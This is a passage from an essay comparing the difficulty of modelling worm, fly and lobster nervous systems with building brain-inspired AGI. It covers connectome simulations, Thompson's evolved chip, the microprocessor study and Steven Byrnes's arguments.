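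The main obstacle was probably a lack of measurements, which low funding probably prolonged. No one yet knows how hard the worm would be to model with good data. Pessimists can fairly say that there is still no finished model, but neither side can treat the past forty years as a proper attempt that failed.

### Current proposals

Current proposals would all settle the question by collecting much more data. In The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Ed Boyden and Konrad Kording propose stimulating neurons in a living worm and recording how the others respond, then preserving the same worm and mapping its wiring and molecules. The mapping would use expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light can resolve fine detail. From the live experiments, researchers would work out each neuron's input-output function, a rule for how it responds to signals from other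 cells, and connect these functions into a simulation of the whole network. The maps of the same worms would help them learn how molecules give rise to those functions.

Michael Skuhersky, who wrote Asterisk's essay on simulating nematodes, wants recordings from thousands of worms. He would analyse them with symbolic regression, a machine-learning method that searches for a formula to fit the data. The formulas would give the strength of every connection and the electrical properties of every cell, which earlier modellers had to guess. Because the same neuron can differ from worm to worm, a small sample might produce an average that describes no individual worm well.

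Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a similar "detail-first" strategy for the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, in which researchers collect everything that might matter and then find out which details a model can do without. They think the work may suit a focused research organisation, a temporary institute with engineers and a single goal, better than a set of university laboratories. No such organisation exists for the worm. Leifer's group has narrower plans. They want to use optical sensors to follow neuropeptides after stimulating a neuron, and Leifer would also like to see how hunger or arousal changes the paths signals take.

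All of these proposals depend on finding out whether a model is right. Boyden and Kording suggest knocking out an ion channel in the model and comparing the result with a worm genetically edited in the same way. Modellers have already tried a simple version with wiring alone. In *Low-dimensional functionality of complex network dynamics* (2013), they stimulated the PLM touch neurons in a model based on the connectome and then deleted other cells. Removing the AVB neurons destroyed the model's activity pattern for forward crawling, while removing the AVA neurons left it intact. Real worms can't crawl forwards without AVB, but they can without AVA. This was a demanding test for such a simple model, but it covered only one behaviour and two types of neuron. A model of the whole animal would have to get hundreds of such predictions right, including some about worms that have learned something.

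## The fruit fly: what a wiring diagram can and cannot reproduce

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has about 460 times as many neurons in its brain as the worm has in its whole body, yet fly models are ahead of worm models in some respects. This suggests that nervous systems do not become steadily harder to model as they get bigger.

### The maps

FlyWire, published in October 2024, is the first connectome of an adult fly's whole brain. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, counted 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in one female. Software traced the neurons through electron-microscope images, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes, according to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* When the team compared FlyWire with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain,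 the number of cells of each type and the strong connections largely matched, so one fly's wiring is a reasonable guide to another's. The mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells, varies more.

FlyWire stops at the neck, so it leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and with it most of the route from the brain to the legs. Two maps published in 2026 include the cord. The first, from a team led by laboratories at Harvard and Princeton, came out in June (Scientific Frontline, *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped*, 2026). *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) followed on 3 September with a map of a male's central nervous system. That map contains about 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete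 connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement by MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the work. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* puts the number of connections at 125 million.

Like the worm's map, the fly maps leave out the strength of the synapses. But for the fly, software can predict from the images which transmitter each neuron releases, so modellers can make a good guess at whether each connection is excitatory or inhibitory.

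### A brain model with one free parameter

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned FlyWire into a running simulation of 127,400 neurons. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses them again, and fires if the total crosses a threshold. For neuron $i$,

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}.$$

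Here $v_i$ is the voltage across the cell's membrane, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is its resting value of −52 millivolts (mV). The variable $g_i$ is the input currently arriving from other neurons, which fades with a time constant $\tau$ of 5 milliseconds. The voltage follows this input more slowly, with a time constant $T$ of 20 milliseconds. If $v_i$ passes −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to −52 mV and can't respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

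When neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by

$$w_{ji} = s_j \, n_{ji} \, W_{\text{syn}}.$$

The map gives $n_{ji}$, the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$. The sign $s_j$ is −1 if $j$'s predicted transmitter is GABA or glutamate, and +1 otherwise. The effect of a single synapse, $W_{\text{syn}}$, is 0.275 mV throughout the brain.

Because the input fades before the voltage can fully respond, a jump in $g_i$ raises $v_i$ by at most about 16% of the jump's size. Raising a resting neuron by the necessary 7 mV with a single jump takes about 44 mV, or roughly 160 excitatory synapses activated together. Smaller inputs can also do it if they arrive in quick succession.

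All neurons share the same threshold and time constants, which the team took from earlier fly research. The model doesn't learn, and its only free parameter is $W_{\text{syn}}$. The team set it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps to extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

### Taste and grooming

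Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. In the model all ten responded to sugar, and eight could drive MN9. The team then used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in real flies, one type at a time. Eleven of these types could drive MN9 in the model, and switching on 10 of them made the flies extend the proboscis. So did switching on 4 of the 95 types that could not drive MN9 in the model.

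The model's most impressive prediction was about Ir94e neurons, taste neurons that biologists had thought attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, but not enough to cancel a strong sugar signal, while bitter-sensing neurons could cancel it completely. Experiments on flies confirmed both results.

Flies also groom their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there fire. Given only the inputs and outputs of this circuit, the model identified the main neurons that biologists already knew. Two groups of antennal neurons connect directly to one of these cells, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would excite it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. In the model, the second group also activates three neurons that inhibit the cell, and silencing them lets the signal through. The team hadn't yet tested this explanation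 in flies, but it shows how a simulation can suggest why a circuit behaves as it does, as well as predict its behavior.

Overall, 91% of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check were consistent with experiments. Most neuron types in the light experiment had no effect on the proboscis, so always guessing "no effect" would have been right for 92 of the 106 types (87%). The model was right for 101 (95%). Its accuracy on the predictions outside that experiment was 84%.

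The team also shuffled the connection weights. Sugar drove MN9 in every simulation with the real weights but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled ones. This is the kind of comparison Liu warns about, because the shuffled brains used a value of $W_{\text{syn}}$ that the team chose to suit the real wiring. The results for Ir94e and grooming are better evidence that the wiring matters, since nobody tuned the model to produce them.

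Some of the errors have plausible causes. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. That is probably why the model missed a cell type that seems to trigger feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also missed one that appears to work through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The predictions also depend on correctly modeling each neurotransmitter as excitatory or inhibitory. If glutamate is excitatory in the model, bitter tastes no longer suppress feeding.

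### Eon Systems' virtual fly

Shiu is now head of engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that connected the model to a simulated body. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced the result on 8 March 2026 in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* and claimed "91% behavior accuracy". That figure matches the share of correct predictions in the 2024 paper, which did not simulate a body. Eon's technical account includes no separate measurement of how closely the virtual fly's behaviour resembles a real fly's.

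That account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), followed two days later and was much more modest. In the demonstration, a virtual fly finds food by taste, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust collects on them, and eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, runs the brain model, and reads the activity of a few neurons associated with steering, walking speed, grooming and feeding. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, then move the body. The company's engineers chose by hand how strongly each of those neurons affects movement. They also included a model of the fly's visual system, but called the model's activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly influenced what the fly did.

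Eon compares its approach to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. That is a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but it means the most lifelike part, the coordinated movement of six legs, doesn't come from the connectome. The feeding and grooming responses do come from it, but Shiu and colleagues had already tested those without a body. So the video added little evidence about how much of a fly's behaviour its wiring can explain.

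Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, thought any random network connected to the body this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, conceding it was "not a full blown copy of a fly", according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Another critique, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, asked whether the model had the pattern of activity that a real fly uses to track its heading. This is a good question because a video of behaviour can't answer it. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed criteria for success.

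### Doom, Mario and Beat Saber

Within days of the male connectome's release in September 2026, programmers were using it to play video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes one project in which frames from the shooting game Doom stimulate sensory neurons, and the resulting activity operates the controls. Damage to the player triggers two dopamine cells as a training signal. In another project, Super Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls. Someone else ran all 166,700 neurons inside Minecraft.

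Mineault enjoyed the demonstrations but found that most of the ones whose code he could inspect didn't show a full loop from sensation to movement. In one, a fly plays Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music. Its creator said that it was overtrained on a single track and didn't generalise to others. The model hardly used its visual input. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself until it did the task. In those cases, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point". With enough training, almost any sufficiently rich network can produce the right output.

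### The digital sphinx

Bingni Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington had already shown this with a deliberately absurd model, in which they gave a fly's body a worm's connectome.

*The digital sphinx* uses the worm's 302 neurons, with graded signals instead of all-or-nothing pulses. The number of synapses sets each connection's strength, and the neurotransmitter sets its sign. The simulated fly has 42 actuators that move its six legs and 148 sensors that measure the angles of its legs and body and how these are changing. Brunton's team fed the sensor readings into the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random combinations, regardless of what each neuron normally detects. They did not train the connectome or these input connections.

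The team connected the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs through an artificial neural network, the only part that learned. They trained it by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, rewarding it for matching the joint movements of real walking flies. After training, the sphinx walked very realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between legs.

Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than a worm has neurons in its whole body. The researchers concluded that the model was biologically meaningless and revealed nothing about either animal. They thought the worm connectome only supplied activity rich enough for the trained network to use, and that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well.

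They didn't test that last claim, and eLife's reviewers objected. In its assessment, published with the paper in August 2026, the journal called the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but asked for more analysis and a better description of the methods. One reviewer wanted the team to replace the worm connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some simpler system. The reviewer also thought the warning should apply to any model with many fitted parameters, and pointed out that imitating a short stretch of walking may not be difficult.

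Two reviewers doubted that the sphinx was as meaningless as its makers said. Worms crawl by rhythmic bending and flies walk by rhythmic stepping, so the trained network may have found a real rhythm in the worm's circuits and adapted it to legs. One reviewer suspected that visual navigation would be much harder to get from a worm's circuits, and also asked how the researchers could have told that the model was meaningless if they hadn't built it that way. Anyone who puts a fly connectome in a fly body faces the same problem, because that pairing looks sensible even if the model is meaningless.

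Even if the sphinx is not completely meaningless, it shows that realistic behaviour is not enough to establish that a model has captured the mechanism behind it. The team also built something that walks without having to understand how a worm's or a fly's nervous system works. The result fails as neuroscience, but it is a small counterexample to the idea that engineers must understand an animal's brain before they can reproduce its behaviour.

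### Testing the wiring itself

One way to answer the reviewer's question is to test a model without training it. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran 172,433 units in a simulated fly, using the Harvard and Princeton map and the parameter values from Shiu's model. The fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources placed behind walls. When the researchers rewired the network but kept each neuron's number of connections and their signs, the fly reached 18%.

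This is much better evidence than Eon's video, but it doesn't show that the connectome can navigate. A hand-written rule compares the smell on the fly's left and right and calculates the turn. The network supplies a number, the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance. That number determines how strongly the fly turns and whether it turns towards the smell or away. In a smaller test with three sources, the researchers replaced the number with a constant, and the rewired fly reached 2.55 sources on average, up from 0.10. The real wiring gets a smell signal to the right output neurons, which is an achievement for an untrained model, but a fixed number steers the fly nearly as well.

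The simulated fly also navigated with unrealistic neural activity, which its path alone would not have revealed. A smell activated 68% of its Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. The researchers had to weaken one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength to get close to the real figure.

Minnick and colleagues learned more by testing pathways one at a time outside the body. Of 15 pathways with known functions, seven met criteria the team had set beforehand and stopped working when the wiring was shuffled. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's input synapses. One failure was in the escape circuit, where the neuron that triggers take-off couldn't activate the motor neuron for the jump. In real flies, an electrical synapse missing from the map helps carry this signal. Adding a connection by hand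 fixed this failure.

Other work on the fly shows that a model can perform well on a task without working the way the fly does. Liu cites two groups of visual-system models that were built with the fly's wiring and trained on the same task. Their average errors were almost identical (5.297 and 5.316), but one type of motion-detecting cell preferred opposite directions in the two groups, so at least one group must not match the real fly.

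Whether a model with real wiring outperforms one with scrambled wiring can depend on which settings the modellers allow. In Liu's own model of the mushroom body, memory accuracy was 0.09 higher with the real output wiring than with a shuffled version when each was tuned separately. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with recordings from flies, it was 0.09 lower with the real wiring. At the most realistic setting, the model with real wiring couldn't learn at all, so the fault was probably in the model, not the fly. Other results held however Liu tuned the models, including the finding that the fly's compass circuit needs its layout to keep a stable sense of direction.

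We also shouldn't expect real wiring to be good at every task. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, evolved simulated foraging animals over 600 generations, some with a compressed fly connectome and others with randomised wiring. Averaged over the whole run, the two groups' fitness didn't detectably differ, and by the last test the connectome group was slightly behind. Adding shortcuts from the senses to the motor outputs considerably improved the connectome group's fitness. An artificial forager can benefit from a shortcut that would be useless or harmful to a fly, so we should judge a model by whether silencing a particular neuron has the same effect in it as in the animal, rather than by its fitness score.

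### Is the fly really ahead of the worm?

By that standard, fly models have done very well. Worm modellers have had a connectome for decades longer, yet Shiu and colleagues got most of 164 experimental predictions right with a simple model that had one free parameter. This could make a fly seem easier to model than a worm.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the worm. Shiu's team chose feeding and grooming because biologists already knew the inputs and outputs and could check the steps between them. The connectome-based worm model that did badly was tested on a harder task, predicting how signals spread throughout the head, and the worm model from 2013 passed a test more like Shiu's. The fly's lead partly reflects how many such tests people have run.

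The worm and the fly also differ in ways that have little to do with size. Few of the worm's neurons seem to fire all-or-nothing pulses, so integrate-and-fire units model it poorly. Fly researchers know what many individual cell types do and can check by activating them. Shiu and colleagues expect their method to fail in circuits that rely heavily on signals outside synapses, and cite the worm as evidence. Causal measurements may well cover the worm better than the fly, since experimenters have stimulated most of the neurons in the worm's head.

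Still, a very simple model predicted parts of the fly's behaviour, even though the fly has 460 times as many neurons as the worm. The difficulty of modelling a circuit seems to depend more on what its cells are like, what researchers have measured and which behaviour they want to reproduce than on how many other neurons the animal has. This counts against the view that science must work through animals in order of brain size, starting with the worm. It counts less strongly against the view that whole animals are hard to model, because feeding and grooming are among the fly's simplest behaviours and no model yet reproduces most of what a fly does.

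## Small circuits with a simple function and an obscure mechanism

A worm or a fly does so many things that it is hard to say when a model of one is finished. Some much smaller systems have a function that anyone can state in a sentence, which makes it easier to compare the difficulty of finding out what a circuit does with that of finding out how it works.

### The stomach of a lobster

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about thirty neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Part of it produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in bursts, always in the same order, about every one and a half seconds. The PD neurons and a pacemaker cell fire first. They inhibit the other two groups, which rebound and fire as the inhibition wears off. The LP neuron recovers faster than the PY neurons, so it fires before them.

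So biologists know in outline how the rhythm arises. It is much harder to say why the particular neurons and synapses of a particular lobster produce it. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely an animal has to set them. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons, one for each group, and seven synapses. They used five realistic versions of the first neuron, five of LP and six of PY. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths and the other three any of six, ranging from no effect at all to enough to dominate the receiving cell. They simulated every combination:

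$$(5 \times 5 \times 6) \times (5^4 \times 6^3) = 20{,}250{,}000 \text{ circuits.}$$

About 20% of these models produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, the team used recordings from 99 lobsters to find the normal range of 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst. All 15 features were in the normal range in 452,516 models (2.2% of the total).

These successful circuits had little in common. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. Only the synapse from LP to PY had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters. Even among circuits whose rhythms matched to within 10% on every feature, most synapses varied over the whole range. Conversely, models with identical synapses could produce very different rhythms if their neurons differed.

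In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich reasonably questioned whether a database of models can show how much real circuits vary. Prinz and colleagues called their own models "semi-realistic" and pointed out that a real circuit also has to work when neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons behave, change its properties. That requirement could rule out many of the 452,516 models. But experimenters had already found severalfold differences between animals in the ion channels of the same neuron, so real circuits do vary quite a lot. Later modellers started from this variation. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 sets of parameters with similar output to make sure that its results didn't depend on one arbitrary choice.

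This makes a lobster's rhythm harder to explain, because there may be no single correct set of values to find, and a model with the right rhythm can easily have the wrong values. It also makes it easier to find a circuit that simply produces the rhythm. At a success rate of 2.2%, picking models at random would turn up a working one after about 45 tries on average, although all of these models already had the right wiring and realistic neurons.

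### Thompson's evolved chip

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to produce an electronic circuit that no one had designed. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment, which he first presented in 1996. He used a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by loading new settings into its memory. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone, using a 10 × 10 block of cells in one corner of the chip.

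A clock would have made the task trivial, because the circuit could have used it to time the input, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to distinguish intervals around 100,000 times longer using only those cells.

He started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a circuit. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones, and scored it by how much the average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. The computer then kept the best string unchanged and made the other 49 by recombining and mutating strings, favouring those with high scores. After 220 generations, the best circuit was basically copying its input to its output. By about generation 4,100, it gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. The run took two to three weeks.

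Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, and only 32 did. Several of these had no path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. The circuit also began to make errors when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

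Thompson and a colleague later explained much of the circuit. They found that it responds to the length of each pulse in the input. As far as they could measure, nothing in the circuit is active during the pulse, yet the output is correct within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. One part begins to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the pulse lasted, and the rest turns this difference into a steady voltage. The unconnected cells sit beside the wires that carry these signals and slightly alter their delays. Thompson and his colleague couldn't explain how the length of the pulse affects the first part. They guessed that a stray electrical charge slowly builds up or drains away, but neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips worked.

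Two people with unlimited access to the circuit's 32 cells explained most of its mechanism but not its core. An engineer who could use a clock signal could replace the circuit with a counter that checks whether the input stays high for more than, say, a fifth of a millisecond.

### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

We can't tell whether the mechanisms in the lobster and the evolved chip are inherently obscure or researchers used the wrong methods. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, an early home computer processor that engineers already understood. They simulated the processor running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour. The simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, which is far better data than anyone has for an animal.

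They also knew what a good explanation would look like, but none of the methods led to it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts needed to carry it out, such as the arithmetic unit and the registers that hold numbers. It then stores the result and fetches the next instruction.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | Several "types", including one that stores information | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
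| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game, and some stopped only one game | Each carries out a small part of a general operation, such as addition, and none is specific to a game |
| Relating each transistor's activity to screen brightness | A few transistors with strong preferences for certain brightness levels | These transistors have no direct role in setting the brightness |
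| Measuring correlations between transistors | Weak correlations within pairs and strong ones across the group, as in brains | What the transistors compute |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall. It also linked two independent parts of the decoder in Donkey Kong |
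| Reducing all the activity to six components | Components that track the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | How the processor carries out instructions |

The second row is probably the most worrying for neuroscience. A biologist who found that removing one cell abolished one behaviour and left others intact would be tempted to conclude that the cell is for that behaviour. The same reasoning applied to the processor would lead to the mistaken conclusion that some transistors are specifically for Donkey Kong.

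The test was harsh in some ways. The simulation was too slow to play the games, so Jonas and Kording recorded the processor only while it started them up. They also conceded that they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, such as the same sum. Good experimenters try to isolate functions in this way, and the work on the fly's taste neurons shows that it can succeed. So the study is evidence against collecting a lot of data and hoping that standard analyses will explain it, but not evidence that brains are impossible to explain.

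The study relied on a simulation of the chip that runs the original games. Enthusiasts had built it by photographing the chip through a microscope and tracing its wiring. They could do this because every transistor follows a known rule. The simulation didn't depend on any of the explanations that the seven methods failed to find, which gives some support to Sandberg and Bostrom's idea that people could copy a brain without being able to explain it.

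### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, generalised from cases like these in a 2020 essay, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level AI.) In the first half, he argues that brains probably do some useful things in ways that are, for practical purposes, impossible to understand. Even simple parts can produce a recognisable pattern for reasons too complicated to summarise, as in Thompson's chip. Neurons are complicated, and evolution will sometimes exploit their side effects.

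For the ganglion, Byrnes relied on Matthew Cobb's book *The Idea of the Brain*, which reports that decades of work on the ganglion's wiring, cells and computer models haven't fully explained it. Cobb also writes that researchers have debated two rival models of how cells in the visual system detect motion for half a century. A 2017 wiring diagram of the relevant part of the fly's brain didn't settle the debate, even though it showed which synapses were excitatory. Byrnes said he hadn't checked Cobb's references.

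The second half argues that none of this makes human-level AI hard to build. If a circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and write ordinary code that does the same. The mechanism may be horribly complicated, but the useful part of its input-output relation can't be, because animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings. In Marr's terms, one can copy the task and the algorithm without the implementation. Byrnes also suggested that because evolution had only slow, parallel neurons to work with, a procedure that is short on a fast computer might need an elaborate circuit in a brain.

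His example was the ganglion. If an AI needs a rhythm, he wrote, he can produce one in a line of Python. It takes only a little more to reproduce the pyloric rhythm, using the averages that Prinz and colleagues measured. For a time $t$ in seconds, let

$$\varphi = \frac{t \bmod 1.509}{1.509},$$

so that $\varphi$ rises from 0 to 1 during each cycle. PD fires while $\varphi < 0.385$, LP fires while $0.533 \le \varphi < 0.797$, and PY fires while $\varphi \ge 0.758$ or $\varphi < 0.106$. These conditions give the average timing in the 99 lobsters and contain no information about how a lobster produces it.

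Byrnes expected the key operating principles of human intelligence to be "dramatically easier" to understand than those of a 100-neuron worm's nervous system. Any detail of the worm's neurons might be an accident or might help the worm in a situation that arises once every five generations, and scientists have no good way to tell which. Human intelligence is a specific set of abilities, such as conversation and invention, so researchers know what they are aiming for.

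### Did he compare like with like?

A commenter objected that Byrnes had used "key operating principles" inconsistently. For humans, the commenter said, he meant the algorithms behind some abilities, but for the worm he meant everything its nervous system does to help it survive and reproduce. The commenter rewrote Byrnes's explanation with the species swapped, so that understanding the worm only required explaining how it finds food and evades predators, while understanding the human required explaining even a molecule that very slightly changes a facial expression.

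Byrnes agreed and added a clarification to the essay. He called it "blindingly obvious" that, like for like, a human nervous system is harder to understand than a worm's. He also granted that one particular worm behaviour, such as fleeing a predator, would be much easier to understand than human intelligence. Together, his answers rank four tasks from easiest to hardest: explaining one worm behaviour, human intelligence, everything about the worm's nervous system, and everything about the human one.

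Premise 2 of the worm argument, that human intelligence is far harder to understand than the worm's nervous system, is therefore true or false depending on which of these tasks we compare. But the task that worm modellers have failed at over the past forty years doesn't exactly match any of the four. They have wanted a model that does most of what a worm does, which is much more than one behaviour but much less than every detail that ever helped a worm survive. Byrnes's argument leaves open whether that task is harder than building human-level AI, but it shows that the number of neurons can't settle the question, because the two projects have different goals.

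The ganglion has the same ambiguity. My three conditions reproduce only the rhythm it produces in the laboratory, and neuromodulators make the real circuit produce many other patterns. A replacement for the ganglion in a living lobster would have to produce those too, and each one would make the program longer. The function looks simple partly because our description leaves most of it out.

### Two mysteries settled since 2020

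Byrnes also used two examples from mathematics, and mathematicians have since settled both. The first was the fifth Busy Beaver number. The $n$th Busy Beaver number is the largest number of 1s that a Turing machine (a very simple computer) with $n$ internal states can leave on an initially blank tape when it halts. Finding it requires knowing which machines never halt, and in 2020 nobody knew this for all the five-state machines. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved in 2024 that the answer is 4,098, and a proof-checking program verified the proof. General methods worked for most of the machines, but a handful needed individual proofs.

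The second was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Byrnes used it as an example of an obvious pattern that nobody could explain after 150 years of intense effort. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof.

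These results weaken the examples as evidence that some things will stay beyond us, but they fit Byrnes's distinction rather well. Romero (2026) points out in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that we now know the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing why. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the proof and gave up after more than 250,000 pages. He has described the general strategy, so the proof isn't a complete mystery, but mathematicians settled the question well before anyone could give a readable explanation.

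### Does general intelligence have a compact function?

A rhythm is easy to reproduce in code because a few conditions describe it completely. People can easily recognise when a machine carries on a conversation, but they can't write a description of that ability as code. If general intelligence is just a very long list of such abilities, the ganglion is a poor guide to how hard general intelligence will be to build.

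Byrnes was most confident that his claim held for the neocortex, the large outer part of a mammal's brain, and much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which control instincts. He wrote that an instinct might help in 500 situations and do harm in 499, in which case there would be no simple explanation of what it is for. The lobster's ganglion, his best example, is an evolved circuit for a fixed rhythm, and in that respect it resembles the brainstem more than the cortex. Because it is the kind of nervous tissue to which he thinks the principle applies least reliably, the case for human intelligence needs separate support.

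He gave that support in a later series of posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. The second post, *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, proposes that large parts of the brain start out producing random signals and become useful only through learning. These parts include the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, which together make up about 90% of the human brain. On this view, the learning procedure is compact even though the knowledge an adult gains through it is enormously complicated, and nobody has to design that knowledge. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished* treats understanding the brain well enough to build human-level AI as a far smaller task than understanding it completely, and compares the smaller task to knowing how to train an image-recognition network.

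As evidence, Byrnes says that newborns seem to control their movements mainly with the brainstem and other parts outside the cortex. He also argues that one learning procedure given different inputs would explain why the cortex has a broadly similar structure throughout, even though different areas handle vision, language and movement. Some regions also appear to mix their inputs at random on a small scale, which would be useless until later cells learned to use the results. However, his confidence comes mostly from having assumed the hypothesis for years and found that it helped him explain other facts, which is hard for others to check. He also says that few neuroscientists have considered the question explicitly.

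Even if he is right, a short procedure can take a long time to find. Byrnes splits the remaining work into three parts. The first is to reverse-engineer the learning procedures, which he thinks might take 5 years, 20 or 100. The second is to copy some of what he calls the steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies the rewards and other signals that guide learning. He thinks engineers need only a little of it, perhaps a drive to explore, a tendency to attend to human speech, and some signals that set up the learning system. He leaves out social instincts because high-functioning sociopaths have very unusual ones and are still generally intelligent. The third is to make the program fast, fix its faults and train it, which he expects to take only a couple of years.

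If the argument fails, I would expect it to fail at the second part. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's division of the brain with approval, but its author has argued since 2016 that evolution probably built many specific cost functions, which train different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. If general intelligence depends on hundreds of these, the target is much less compact than a learning procedure plus two or three drives. But if most of them serve hunger, fear, mating and the like, engineers can leave those out.

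In *Two subsystems*, the third post, Byrnes says that reverse-engineering both parts could plausibly happen within a decade or two, but could take longer. When he revised the series in January 2026, he guessed that superintelligent AI of this kind was 5 to 25 years away, but added that it could be sooner or later. The forecast covers only AI that works on the brain's principles. According to *New version of Intro to brain-like AGI safety*, he doesn't consider today's language models to be AGI. Researchers can test how many drives a brain-like system needs by building and training simple versions, without first finishing a model of the hypothalamus or the worm.

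## Animal skills in robots: the view that simple cognition is the harder part

Premise 2 of the worm argument is that human intelligence is far harder to understand than a worm's nervous system. Since the 1980s, some prominent roboticists have held nearly the opposite view about what is hard to build. They think the hard part of intelligence is what people share with insects, such as seeing, moving and staying alive in a changing world, and that reasoning is a small addition to it.

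### Brooks's argument from evolutionary time

Rodney Brooks, then a roboticist at MIT, argued for this in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) by looking at how evolution had spent its time. He used roughly these dates:

| Arrival | Years ago |
|---|---|
| Single cells | 3.5 billion |
| Photosynthetic plants | 2.5 billion |
| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million |
| Insects | 450 million |
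| Mammals | 250 million |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million |
| Agriculture | 19,000 |
| Writing | under 5,000 |
| Expert knowledge | a few hundred |

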